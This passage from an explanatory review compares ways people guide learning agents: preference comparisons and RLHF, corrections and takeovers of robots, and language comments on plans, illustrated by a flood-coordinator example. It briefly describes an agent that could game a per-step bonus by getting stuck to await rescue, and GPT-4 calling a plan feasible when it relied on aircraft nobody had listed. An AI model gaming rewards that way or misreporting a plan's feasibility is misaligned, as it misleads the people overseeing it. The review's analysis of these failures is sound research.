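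Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, come closer to that ideal. Their program tracks the probabilities of different reward functions and of different ways the world might respond to actions. It draws two guesses from these probabilities, works out the best policy for each, and runs both policies so that a person can judge which result is better. The coordinator would then choose between two plausible candidates for the best plan.

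Their version of the formula also accounts for the competence of the person answering by multiplying the gap in value by a number β. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either plan. The probability of choosing plan A rises from 73 percent at β = 1 to 88 percent at β = 2. Agnihotri and colleagues prove limits on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one, and they report better results than earlier methods in simulations and image generation. The proofs assume a finite set of states and actions, and that the program is given the features of a plan that could matter in advance.

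Another approach is to let the trainer choose which behaviours to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that sorts clips of behaviour into a circular tree of similar groups. The user clicks on two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. Each choice yields as many pairs as the larger group has members, so comparing a group of eight with a group of five gives eight pairs. Using every possible pair, which would be 40 in this example, often left the agent stuck with mediocre behaviour.

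Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both this interface and the ordinary one to train the one-legged robot to move to the right, with 21 minutes of feedback in each session. They produced 86.7 percent more preferences with the groups, and a slightly smaller share of these contradicted the true reward (10.8 percent, against 12.8). However, the count includes all the pairs that the program derived from each choice, so people did not necessarily make 86.7 percent more judgements.

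Whether the robots learned to move better is less clear. Their average true reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, and groups won in seven of the ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, and if both methods were equally likely to win each session, groups would win at least seven of ten about 17 percent of the time.

The larger claim in the abstract, a 69.34 percent improvement in the trained policies, comes from simulated trainers. The one that stood in for a person exploring the tree chose its groups by their true rewards, which a real person cannot see. When every simulated trainer gave the same number of preferences, that trainer's lead over ordinary pairs was no longer statistically significant, and groups picked by software did worse than ordinary pairs. Several pairs drawn from one choice are evidently less useful than several separate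 choices. Participants also found the group interface more mentally demanding.

### Language models and artificial judges

Developers later used the same method to train chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model is usually a language model too, with an extra layer that outputs one number for the whole answer instead of one for each step.

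Lambert thinks this training mainly changes a model's style. In his example, a model that has only learned to continue text is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the name, then adds a jumble of unrelated facts. After the full training, a similar model gives the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stops. Developers now combine this step with others, including reinforcement learning on problems where software can check the answer.

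AI judges now supply many of the labels. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, popularised the practice. People write a list of principles. A language model then reads a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and picks the answer that better fits those principles. The rest of the training process stays the same. More recent systems often give the judge a list of criteria for each prompt. If a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the judge might check that there are exactly five and that each comes from a different culture.

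As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI labels as consistent but biased. He cites research in which language models favoured their own answers. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but bias does not. Some developers therefore send the hardest cases to people and most of the rest to AI. Lambert knows of no study that has worked out the best mix across a broad range of tasks.

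An AI judge could compare thousands of simulated flood response plans overnight. It would still need a principle for weighing the needs of a dialysis patient against those of people on a roof, and the coordinator cannot state one.

Agnihotri and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences for language models in fixed batches, because it is impractical to keep asking people during training. This risks the problem the 2017 group saw in Pong, because the labels in a batch describe what an earlier version of the model did.

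### Turning running scores into comparisons

Comparing clips takes a trainer's attention away from what the agent is doing now. Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen's method, instead derives comparisons from the running scores that 50 people gave in the GUIDE experiments.

The reason was the inconsistency Ji and Chen had found in those scores. They passed each three-frame snippet of play through a network that summarises images, and plotted the summaries on a map where similar snippets lie close together. For most of the 50 trainers, neighbouring points did not have similar scores, although the pattern was less obvious in Bowling. For one trainer, they also took eight snippets from each game and matched each with the most similar snippet at least 100 steps away. These nearly identical pairs had very different scores.

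This is weaker evidence for the shift in standards that Ji and Chen suspect, because the maps do not show whether early scores were generally more lenient than later ones. A lapse of attention, or a score the trainer meant for something a few seconds earlier, would look the same on the maps.

Pref-GUIDE assumes only that a trainer's standard stays the same for five seconds. It takes ten consecutive samples, which cover that time, and compares each with every other, giving 45 pairs. In each pair, it treats the sample with the higher score as the preferred one. The ten-sample window then moves along by one sample, so someone who gave 1,200 scores would supply 10,755 different pairs. The pairs hold less information than the scores because they leave out the size of each difference, but they no longer depend on the trainer meaning the same thing by 0.6 in the first minute and the ninth.

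Small differences between scores may mean nothing, especially when the scores come from the position of a mouse. Pref-GUIDE therefore records a tie if two scores differ by less than 5 percent of the range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores of 0.62 and 0.55 would tie, but 0.62 would beat 0.30. The agents did worse when Ji and Chen removed either this margin or the five-second window.

A second version gives each of the 50 trainers a separate reward model and has all 50 models vote on every pair. A model whose two predictions are very close gives half a vote to each side. If 35 models vote for the first snippet, 10 vote for the second and 5 split their votes, the label is 0.75. A final reward model learns from these fractions, which preserve the level of agreement among the models. In the tests, fractions worked better than a simple majority vote.

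To compare the methods, Ji and Chen took the GUIDE agents from the end of human guidance and trained them without people for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each of the two maze games. They show the results as curves without giving numbers, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than how much they differ.

For the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, learning from comparisons between a single trainer's scores worked better in all three games than GUIDE, which predicts the scores directly. It did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure when all 50 trainers were included. Comparing each score only with neighbouring scores helps when a good trainer's standard changes, but it cannot correct for careless scoring.

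Voting did better in Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, where it beat both GUIDE and the reward formula that experts had written, and did about as well with all 50 trainers as with the best 15. In Bowling, a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons did better than voting, although Ji and Chen claim elsewhere in the same paper that voting won in all three games.

The advantage over GUIDE is hard to interpret because each GUIDE reward model learned from one person, while the voting model drew on 50. Ji and Chen did not test a version of GUIDE that averaged 50 people's predicted scores, so part of the gain may come from the additional people. All 50 people also had the same goal, and a vote is harder to justify when people want different things.

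The five-second window would be hard to apply to slower work. Ten consecutive scores from the flood coordinator would span ten hours, and the hospital's generator might fail during that time.

### What a comparison leaves out

When the coordinator chooses plan A, the agent isn't told why. Plan A may keep a boat near the hospital and also send fewer boats upstream after dark, and either could explain the choice. If the reward model gives weight to the wrong feature, it will score later plans incorrectly until some comparison separates the two. Kompatscher and colleagues describe a robot whose trainer wants it to walk but only ever chooses standing over lying down, so the robot will learn to stand still. They advise trainers to include less obvious comparisons, such as crawling against lying still.

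A comparison also doesn't record how much better one option is. The coordinator's choice produces the same label whether the preferred plan reaches the farm ten minutes sooner or saves nine lives. The learned rewards differ in size, but the differences reflect how reliably people choose one option over another. If everyone always prefers the slightly faster plan, the formula will give it a much higher reward than the other plan.

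Developers have tried to restore information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Lambert reports that for Llama 2, Meta asked for a larger gap in reward when the preference was stronger. If one answer was rated 5 and the other 2, the loss function subtracted 3 from the predicted gap, so a gap of 1, which would otherwise produce a fairly small loss, produced a large one. Meta dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk as the models grew. That may be reasonable for chatbot answers, where most differences are matters of taste, but it is weak evidence about whether the method would help with plans in which some differences are fatal.

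Long plans are also harder to learn from, because one label on a 24-hour plan covers 24 assignments and doesn't show which of them was the mistake. Some methods skip the reward model and apply the formula directly to the policy, as *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. The value of a plan then depends on the probability that the policy would produce it, which is the product of the probabilities of all its actions. As a result, a preference for plan A tends to make all of A's actions more likely, including the bad ones.

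Comparing shorter clips helps narrow down the fault, and the same paper argues that comparing single moments can be easier and more informative. Christiano and colleagues found the reverse in their robotics tasks, where they would have needed many more comparisons of single frames to get the same results. Lee and colleagues also got better results with longer clips. People need enough context to see what is going on. For language models, developers can ask people to mark each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, which locates the error but requires many more labels.

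People can judge a mathematical proof step by step because they can check each line against the ones before it. This is harder when a decision's consequences appear later. For example, sending three boats east at noon may look sensible until the west needs them at four o'clock. By then the coordinator may know exactly which assignment was wrong, and changing it would take less time than comparing another twenty plans.

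## How does an agent learn when a person corrects it or takes over?

A person correcting an agent may act late, make mistakes, or have a different solution in mind. Methods for learning from corrections differ mainly in how reliable they assume the person is.

### How copying goes wrong

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which copies a person's decisions and needs no reward function. The coordinator assigns the 12 boats by hand for several days, and a program fits a policy that predicts each assignment from the situation at the time.

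A cloned policy makes occasional mistakes, and each mistake changes the situation in which it must act next. If it sends four boats to a district that needed one, the fleet is soon in an arrangement the coordinator would never have produced. The recordings contain no similar arrangement, so the next assignment is likely to be worse.

Suppose the policy errs in 1 percent of familiar situations and a run lasts 100 decisions. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, it would make one mistake per run on average. If the first mistake instead leads to situations where every later decision is wrong, the average rises to about 37. For an error rate ε and T decisions, the worst-case bound on the number of mistakes grows as εT². Here that is 0.01 × 100², or 100, so the bound does not rule out the policy getting every decision wrong.

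Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell tackled this problem in 2011 with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the person's advice in the situations that the agent gets itself into:

1. Train a first policy on demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
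5. Repeat from step 2.

After a few rounds, the data include situations caused by the agent's own mistakes. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-OIL* that this kind of feedback reduces the growth in error from quadratic to linear. The bound becomes a constant times εT, and εT is 1 in the example. This bound holds only if the program can fit the person's answers well across all the rounds. The constant depends on how hard it is for an expert to recover from one mistake, so it is large if a boat goes over a weir at noon and can't come back.

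DAgger also asks something awkward of the person, who has to say what to do while the agent stays in control. It is like calling out steering angles from the passenger seat. HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated") hands over the wheel instead. The agent acts until the person decides to take over, and the person acts until they are ready to give control back. The program adds the person's actions to the data and trains the agent to imitate them. The behaviour during training is therefore a mixture:

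π′(a | s) = g · π_h(a | s) + (1 − g) · π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's policy, π_h is the person's policy, and g is the probability that the person is in control. DAgger and HG-DAgger both treat π_h as correct, so neither has a way to improve on it.

### Takeovers as a warning and as experience

Reinforcement learning can use a takeover without assuming that the person acts well. One method, RLIF, uses only the fact that the person stepped in. It turns the start of an intervention into a negative reward, as Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniIntervene++*. If the penalty is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, an action three steps before the takeover loses about 0.73. The agent learns to avoid whatever tends to come before a takeover, so the person has to recognise trouble but doesn't have to know how best to fix it. But the absence of an intervention has to be informative too. If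 nobody objects when boats sit idle, an agent that learns only from objections may leave them idle.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a method that treats the person's actions as extra experience. An operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure, which are used to train a program to recognise a finished task. On most tasks, the robot earns a reward only for finishing. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to go wrong.

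The program keeps one store of everything that happens in training and another of only what people did, and it draws half of every training batch from each. If people supplied 1,000 of 20,000 recorded steps, each of their steps would come up about 20 times as often as each of the robot's. The agent learns from both stores by estimating Q, the total reward it can expect after each action. A clumsy correction does less lasting harm than it would under HG-DAgger, because the agent comes to prefer whichever action leads to success soonest.

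Luo, Xu and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train robot arms on 12 skills, including inserting a memory card, fitting the panels of an IKEA shelf, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Eleven skills took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and threading a timing belt over two pulleys took 6. The trained robots then succeeded in all 100 trials of each skill, though the true failure rate could still be up to about 3 percent. Policies trained by imitation succeeded in 49.7 percent of trials on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. For ten of the skills, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, trained with as many episodes as HIL-SERL and roughly as many interventions.

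Corrections mattered a lot on some tasks but made no difference on others. When the researchers replaced corrections with 200 demonstrations, the success rate fell to 48 percent for the memory card and to zero for a car dashboard that two robot arms had to assemble, but stayed at 100 percent for the pan. The Jenga robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own attempts, without live corrections, because a person can't usefully intervene while its whip is swinging.

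### When people step in, and what they do

Researchers often develop these methods with simulated people, which cost less than real participants and don't get tired. The simulations usually assume that a person steps in as soon as the agent picks a bad action, and then acts nearly perfectly. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested both assumptions by having eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely each supervise a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs yielded about 200,000 recorded steps, and a person was in control for roughly 40,000 of them.

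To judge these steps, the researchers trained a strong agent on each task and used its value function, V\*. V\* is high when the strong agent could finish soon and low when it would need a long time.

The first finding concerned timing. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not the person took over at that moment. What differed was recent progress, which the researchers measured as

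V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k})

or the change in value over the last k steps. People tended to step in after the value had levelled off or fallen. The researchers turned this into a simulated supervisor that takes over with one probability when progress drops below a threshold and with another probability otherwise. The best fit looked back nine steps and set the threshold at −0.158, so the arm had to be losing ground, and standing still was not enough.

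The progress model predicts individual takeovers poorly. On new data, it predicted 61 percent of the real takeovers, but only 17.5 percent of the takeovers it predicted happened. A model based on bad actions did worse, predicting 45 percent of the real takeovers, with only 11 percent of its predictions correct. The progress model was much better at predicting which learning methods would work. Four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and the model ranked the six in the same order as the real results. A random ordering would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching, but the real ranking could easily change with four different participants.

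The second finding was that the corrections were often poor. By the strong agent's estimate, an action taken during an intervention left the arm 3.16 times as far from finishing, in steps, as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. Almost a third of the interventions moved the arm further from success. One wasted step should seldom triple the time remaining, so the value function may be underrating moves that the strong agent rarely tried, making the corrections look worse than they were. The participants also had a simplified controller that could not rotate the gripper. Even so, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant.

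Third, people and agents often seemed to solve the task in different ways. At the same points in a task, the fully trained agent preferred different actions from those the person had taken, although both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that one may have grasped an object from the left and the other from the right. Imitation can do damage in such cases, because an agent that averages a left grasp and a right grasp will collide with the object. Similarly, a coordinator who supplies the east by the northern channel could confuse an agent that has learned to use the southern one, even if both routes work.

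### A bonus for following the person

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, treats an intervention as a hint about where to explore. It adds a small bonus, b, to the task reward for every step that a person controls. The agent therefore tries actions like the person's, but drops them if they don't lead to success.

A simple bonus would backfire because the agent could earn more by getting stuck and waiting for help than by finishing the task. If finishing earns 1 point, the bonus b is 0.1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and a rescue takes 20 steps, the bonuses add up to about 1.8 points. HIL-SERL can have a milder version of this problem even without a bonus. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success early in training, because such takeovers inflate the agent's estimates.

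Q-OIL avoids this with two value estimates. The task estimate ignores the bonus and learns towards

r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The optimistic estimate learns towards

r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

and the agent chooses its actions by this second estimate. Since both formulas take the value of the future from the task estimate, the bonus raises the value of the person's own actions and goes no further back. The moments before the rescue gain nothing. Q-OIL also includes a weak pull towards imitating the person. In simulations, its success rate stayed steady as the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single estimate broke down at the higher values.

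With the four participants, Q-OIL performed best of the methods tested and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger made some progress, but HIL-SERL and RLIF learned almost nothing in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. On a real robot arm, the tasks were putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rate on these was 10 to 50 percent higher than the other methods', with almost 30 percent less human effort. One person supervised all the training on the real arm, and each test had only 10 to 20 attempts.

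Teegavarapu and colleagues also used the method to improve a large pretrained robot model on two-armed tasks. The improved model slipped a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. In a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the best competing method, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

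When the researchers simulated a flawless supervisor, most of the methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's advantage therefore depends on human supervisors being imperfect, which the study's data suggest is the case.

### Other answers to imperfect corrections

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, vary how closely the agent imitates people from one situation to the next. Their method, SiLRI, fits a model of what people do in each state, including how much their actions vary. People picking up a decorative knot all move in much the same way, but they fumble differently when hanging it on a small hook. SiLRI holds the agent close to the human average where people agree and lets it go its own way where they don't. The quantity it minimises is

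[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

where β(s) is the average human action and λ(s) is a learned weight. The weight rises when the agent strays further than the spread of human actions allows, and falls when it stays within that range. In one task λ climbed above 1 early in training and later settled near 0.3, so imitation went from more than half of the total weight to less than a quarter.

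SiLRI reached 90 percent success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, it held a 100 percent success rate after an hour, while HG-DAgger dropped to 40 percent as its data filled up with clumsy corrections. But agreement is only a rough guide to quality, because SiLRI would also copy a coordinator who consistently overlooks the farm.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of people's successes. A separate program learns from successful human runs how much reward to expect from a sensible action in each state, and the method penalises the agent if its own estimate for that action is lower. When a person takes over, the agent also lowers its estimates for up to ten of its own preceding actions. The method sets a "fence" around actions that resemble what people have done, and pushes the agent back towards the human example only when it goes outside. Within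 the fence, the agent can choose whichever action it estimates will work best.

Leaving the robot free inside the fence seems to help. On a two-cable routing task, ReF-HIL reached 90 percent success after about 70 minutes, while a version that also penalised differences inside the fence reached 45 percent. Each version had only one training run. On gear assembly, however, the robot did slightly better without the fence.

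The same methods score very differently from one laboratory to another. These are average success rates over the tasks in each study's final tests:

| Study | Tasks | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | 12 | 50% (plain imitation on two tasks) | 100% | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 | 72% | 42% | 88% | – |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 5 | 42% | 5% | 20% | 96% |

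Each group's method performed best in that group's own tests. This doesn't necessarily make the comparisons unfair, because test conditions differed between studies. Zhao and colleagues let objects move up to 30 centimetres in each direction and rotate freely, whereas they say earlier studies allowed less than 10 centimetres of movement. They also trained for 40 to 65 minutes on these tasks, less time than HIL-SERL took on most of its original tasks. A result such as "100 percent success" therefore depends on the workspace, time limit and operator as well as the method, and none of these studies includes an independent comparison of all four methods under the same conditions.

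When the operator steps in also affects learning. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small mistake slowed training, so they wrote a procedure in which the operator completes the first three to five episodes by hand. After that, if the robot goes badly wrong, the operator leaves it alone until time runs out. The operator steps in earlier on the next attempt only if the robot has gone wrong twice in the same place, and demonstrates the whole task again after five failures in a row. The researchers admit that nobody can follow this procedure strictly. It also assumes that failures do little harm. A flood coordinator could not let boats go to the wrong district until time ran out, except in a simulator.

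### Replacing the supervisor

All of these methods need someone to watch the robot, and that person may have to work hard. When Lin and colleagues trained HIL-SERL on five tasks, a person controlled the robot for 54 percent of the steps. Two recent systems try to do without a human operator.

Liu et al.'s AutoSERL uses the robot's position, rather than an operator's judgement, to decide when to intervene. Someone records one successful demonstration and marks two points on it, one at a safe distance from the object and one where the robot is in firm contact with it. During training, the program compares the robot's position with a section of the recorded path, which moves forward over time. If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from that section, the program steers it back, unless that would mean moving backwards. If the robot makes almost no progress for 20 steps between the two marked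 points, the program returns it to the safe point and replays the recording from there. The program stops intervening permanently once the robot finishes an episode with fewer than ten interventions.

On six tasks, such as inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon, AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts. On five of them, it needed no more training time than HIL-SERL, and it learned the spoon task in 35 minutes instead of 70. But the objects started in the same place every time, except in one extra test with the plug, and people still labelled each attempt as a success or a failure.

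One recording also contains only one way to recover. Lin and colleagues tried AutoSERL on a task where the robot had to move a ring. In one run the gripper missed the ring and closed, and the program guided the arm back to the recorded path without reopening the gripper. The robot then continued to the destination without the ring. AutoSERL succeeded on 53 percent of attempts at this task.

Lin and colleagues' system, UniIntervene++, learns when to help. At each decision point it can leave the agent in control, steer the robot arm back towards a successful demonstration, or run a program that estimates where the objects are and carries out a sequence of movements and grasps. It estimates the value of each option from the results so far, with a small penalty for using help. From time to time it makes the agent act alone to test its progress, and it lengthens these tests when the agent passes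 them. In the ring task, the agent's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent as its success rate rose from zero to 88 percent.

The average success rate over five tasks was 89.67 percent, against 83.67 percent for HIL-SERL, and people controlled the robot for only 0.77 percent of the steps. The robot still had help for 56 percent of its training steps, almost all of it automatic. The 0.77 percent figure also excludes time people spent watching. A person remained available to stop the robot in an emergency, which limits how many robots one supervisor could look after.

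Most of the human work had moved to an earlier stage, designing the program of movements and grasps. When Lin and colleagues removed this program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. The designer had to know how to do the task, and the robot had to be able to locate the objects. In effect, the system trains a better policy for a task that people can already describe in code.

### When failure shows too late

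These substitutes depend on conditions that hold at a robot's workbench. A program can measure how far the robot has strayed from a known way to succeed, and a stall is visible almost at once. A person or a classifier can tell whether the attempt worked, and someone can put the plug back and start again. The longest attempts in the ReF-HIL experiments lasted 20 seconds (200 steps).

The flood meets none of these conditions. A good set of assignments for today's flood may look nothing like last year's, so distance from a recorded plan is weak evidence of a mistake. Progress is also hard to see. Suppose the mistake is sending three boats east at noon. A coordinator who steps in only when things have visibly stopped improving will take over at four o'clock, when the west runs short of boats. HG-DAgger would learn from what the coordinator did at four. RLIF would penalise the noon decision, but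 less heavily than those at one, two and three o'clock, which were closer to the takeover. An agent could work out which decision was to blame over many similar episodes, but while a robot gets hundreds of episodes in an afternoon, a district may get one flood in ten years.

A simulator would supply the repetitions, and an automatic supervisor could then run all night, though someone would still have to tell the supervisor which outcomes count as success. None of these experiments tested a task with delays like this, so the methods might cope better than this reasoning suggests. A coordinator who corrects a plan before it takes effect also avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to wait for the failure, but the coordinator has to be able to foresee it.

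A takeover, like a comparison, doesn't include the person's reason. When the coordinator sends two more boats to the hospital because its generator has failed, the agent records only the move and the situation it could observe. If it could not observe the generator, it may send two boats there again tomorrow, even if the power is back on. The coordinator could have prevented this by taking about two seconds to say "the generator is down".

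## Can people steer a planning system in ordinary language?

A coordinator can use a sentence to give an agent information that a score or a takeover leaves out. "The generator is down, so keep two boats at the hospital until it's running again" contains an order, the reason for it and the condition for ending it. A language model can use that sentence without a reward model or further training. It is harder to tell whether the plan it writes matches what the coordinator intended.

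### Draft, comment, revise

Usually, a person describes the situation, a language model drafts one or more plans, the person comments on them, and the model writes a new version. At every turn, the program sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, the reference material, and all the drafts and comments so far. The model uses this text without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers call this in-context learning.

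Goecks and Waytowich (2023) applied the method to disaster relief in *DisasterResponseGPT*. Both work at the Army Research Laboratory and later helped write the SIML agenda. Their prompt contained a plan template and US Federal Emergency Management Agency guidance on earthquakes and landslides. The user supplied the scenario, objective, available teams and main problems. The program returned three plans, and the user picked one and refined it.

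Goecks and Waytowich tested the program on one fictional scenario. An earthquake had set off a landslide that blocked the main road into a small Californian city and destroyed nearby houses, and the hill looked likely to slide again. The user had an excavation team, two search units with dogs, a medical team and a geotechnical team. Goecks and Waytowich tried three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard) and judged the final plans comparable in quality to one that a person had written, but they did not score the plans or run them in a simulator.

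In the published conversations, the user asked GPT-3.5 for separate searches "for before and after the blockage", apparently meaning the houses on either side of it. The human plan sent one search unit to the near side and the other into the city by a different route. GPT-3.5 seems to have interpreted the words as referring to time. It planned a second search once the road was clear, to check that nobody had been trapped "since the road blockage". Under this plan, people on the far side would have had to wait for the excavators. Goecks and Waytowich nevertheless judged GPT-3.5's plan the closest to the human one, because no other model assigned a team to survivors "after" the blockage.

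A revision can also follow a comment exactly and leave a worse problem in place. The user asked GPT-4 to write out each team's full name. GPT-4 did so, and the new version showed that the units with search dogs were assigned to help clear the road as well as look for survivors. The user's next comment was about something else, and the assignment stayed in the final plan.

Another of GPT-4's drafts relied on aircraft, although the user had listed none. GPT-4 still described the plan as feasible. The prompt had told it to explain why each plan was feasible, so it would have given an explanation whether or not the plan could work. A coordinator who reads such a plan quickly may take the explanation as evidence that somebody has checked the plan.

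### Running the plan in a simulator

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used the same loop for military planning, this time with a simulator. GPT-4 received a mission objective, a terrain description, the type and position of every unit, and extracts from military doctrine. Some tests added a map image. The model had to give each of 16 friendly units one order in a format that a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II could carry out. A plan earned ten points for each friendly unit that crossed a river and each opposing unit eliminated, and lost ten each time a friendly unit retreated or was destroyed.

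Before any comments, plans based on text alone scored higher on average than several reinforcement-learning programs that had trained on the same scenario. Plans that also used the map image only matched those programs. Two rounds of comments raised the average score and made scores more consistent. The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert who had played the scenario 15 times.

COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods did, even after the comments. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this was because each unit kept its first order until the end, while the expert and the learning programs could react throughout. The experiment therefore did not test whether comments help while a plan is under way, as the flood coordinator would need them to.

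The evidence about comments is weaker than the scores suggest. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich applied the same two comments to every plan. The first told both aviation units to engage the opposing aviation unit. The second said which unit should hold a particular bridge and how to divide most of the other units. Giving a model the same detailed instructions for every plan tends to make the plans alike, so the drop in variability is unsurprising. The higher scores show that the model could apply good advice from someone who already knew the scenario, but a commander seeing it for the first time might give worse advice.

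The sample was also small. Each version of the system produced five plans, and each plan ran ten times in a game with little randomness, so each version's 50 runs mostly repeat five results.

COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds, whereas the best learning program needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. That comparison leaves out GPT-4's own enormous training, but it reflects what a planning staff would experience. The staff could also change the forces or terrain without retraining anything. Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would plan.

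Requiring orders in a fixed format also lets ordinary software check them. If the flood program must list a destination for every boat, the software can check that the plan uses only 12 boats and that one of them is near the hospital. This would catch a plan that breaks a rule it is described as following, but not the misunderstanding about the landslide, because the software would be checking the plan against the wrong interpretation.

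Letting people point at what they mean might help with that. In the landslide example, a user who could attach a comment to the far side of the road would not have needed the word "after". AMBIPOM, the prototype in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), lets users attach a comment to one part of a plan or rearrange its overall structure. In a controlled study, each participant used both AMBIPOM and a similar program that offered only general comments and small manual edits.

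### Letting the system ask the questions

Open comments also depend on the person noticing what is wrong or missing. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied people who ask a language model to build a website but lack the expertise or time to specify it fully. Such people may also be unable to check the finished code, so the group's system asks them a series of small questions before it builds anything.

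It starts from a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" and proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the task into a tree. The main branches are the product overview, core functions, technical requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and the design of the user's experience. Each branch ends in specific topics.
2. It takes one topic and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
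3. It summarises the answers as a preference and adds this to the preferences it has already collected.
4. It revises the rest of the tree in the light of those preferences, then moves to the next topic.
5. When no topics remain, it writes a requirements document for a programmer or another AI system to follow.

A flood version might first ask the coordinator to rank the hospital, the people on roofs and the isolated farms. If the hospital came first, the system could add questions about the hospital's generator and how many patients the crews could move. If the coordinator said that no boat would travel after dark, the system could drop its questions about night crews. Each question is easy to answer, and the answers add up to a specification that the coordinator might not have been able to write alone.

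To test the method, Zhou and colleagues needed to know what each user really wanted. They took 37 cases based on real websites and had language models write a detailed requirements document for each. A language model then played a non-expert user who knew the contents of that document but began with only a short request. Another model judged the result against a checklist. The alignment score is the share of items on the checklist that the new document satisfied:

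alignment score = requirements satisfied / all requirements

The group compared the question tree with an ordinary chat and with coding tools that wrote the document straight from the request:

| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary chat | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

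The 54 percent improvement in the abstract is the gain over ordinary chat with Gemini. The gain over Claude Code, the coding tool that used Claude, was only 3.5 percent. With two of the three models, chatting with the user produced a worse document than asking nothing. The coding tools may just write better documents than plain chat does, but the result is still a reason not to assume that more conversation means better guidance.

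Most of the benefit seems to come from carrying answers forward. In a test on core functions, easier questions alone improved the score by 4.7 percent. When a small model also updated the tree after each topic, the improvement was 11.7 percent. Websites that Claude Opus 4.5 built from the improved documents satisfied 66 percent of the requirements, compared with 34 percent for sites built from documents written without questions.

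These scores depend heavily on language models, which wrote the target documents and the checklists, played the users and did most of the judging. When Zhou and colleagues checked parts of this setup, human reviewers found only 0.5 percent of the checklist items unreasonable. Three different models also usually agreed when judging the same documents, though that doesn't show that people would agree with them.

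The simulated user was less convincing. Human annotators agreed with one another 72 percent of the time on 272 questions, and the simulated user matched only 68 percent of the answers they agreed on. The group chose the model behind it because Claude and GPT-5 did not play the part of someone who doesn't know or doesn't care.

Only one real person used the system, a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The documents improved as this person answered more questions, and the person said the system allowed "detailed and in-depth control". Zhou and colleagues report no comparison with the same person using ordinary chat. The person also worked from requirements the researchers had supplied, whereas the flood coordinator has no such document.

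One of these cases shows that easy questions can give people a false impression of control. The person was specifying a tool that warns when a website becomes slow. When the system asked how sensitive the alerts should be and what should count as slow, the person chose the "recommended" answer both times, leaving most of the decisions to the model. The resulting document at least partly met seven of the nine requirements in the published extract. It left out a way for other software to use the tool and a version that technical staff could run by typing commands.

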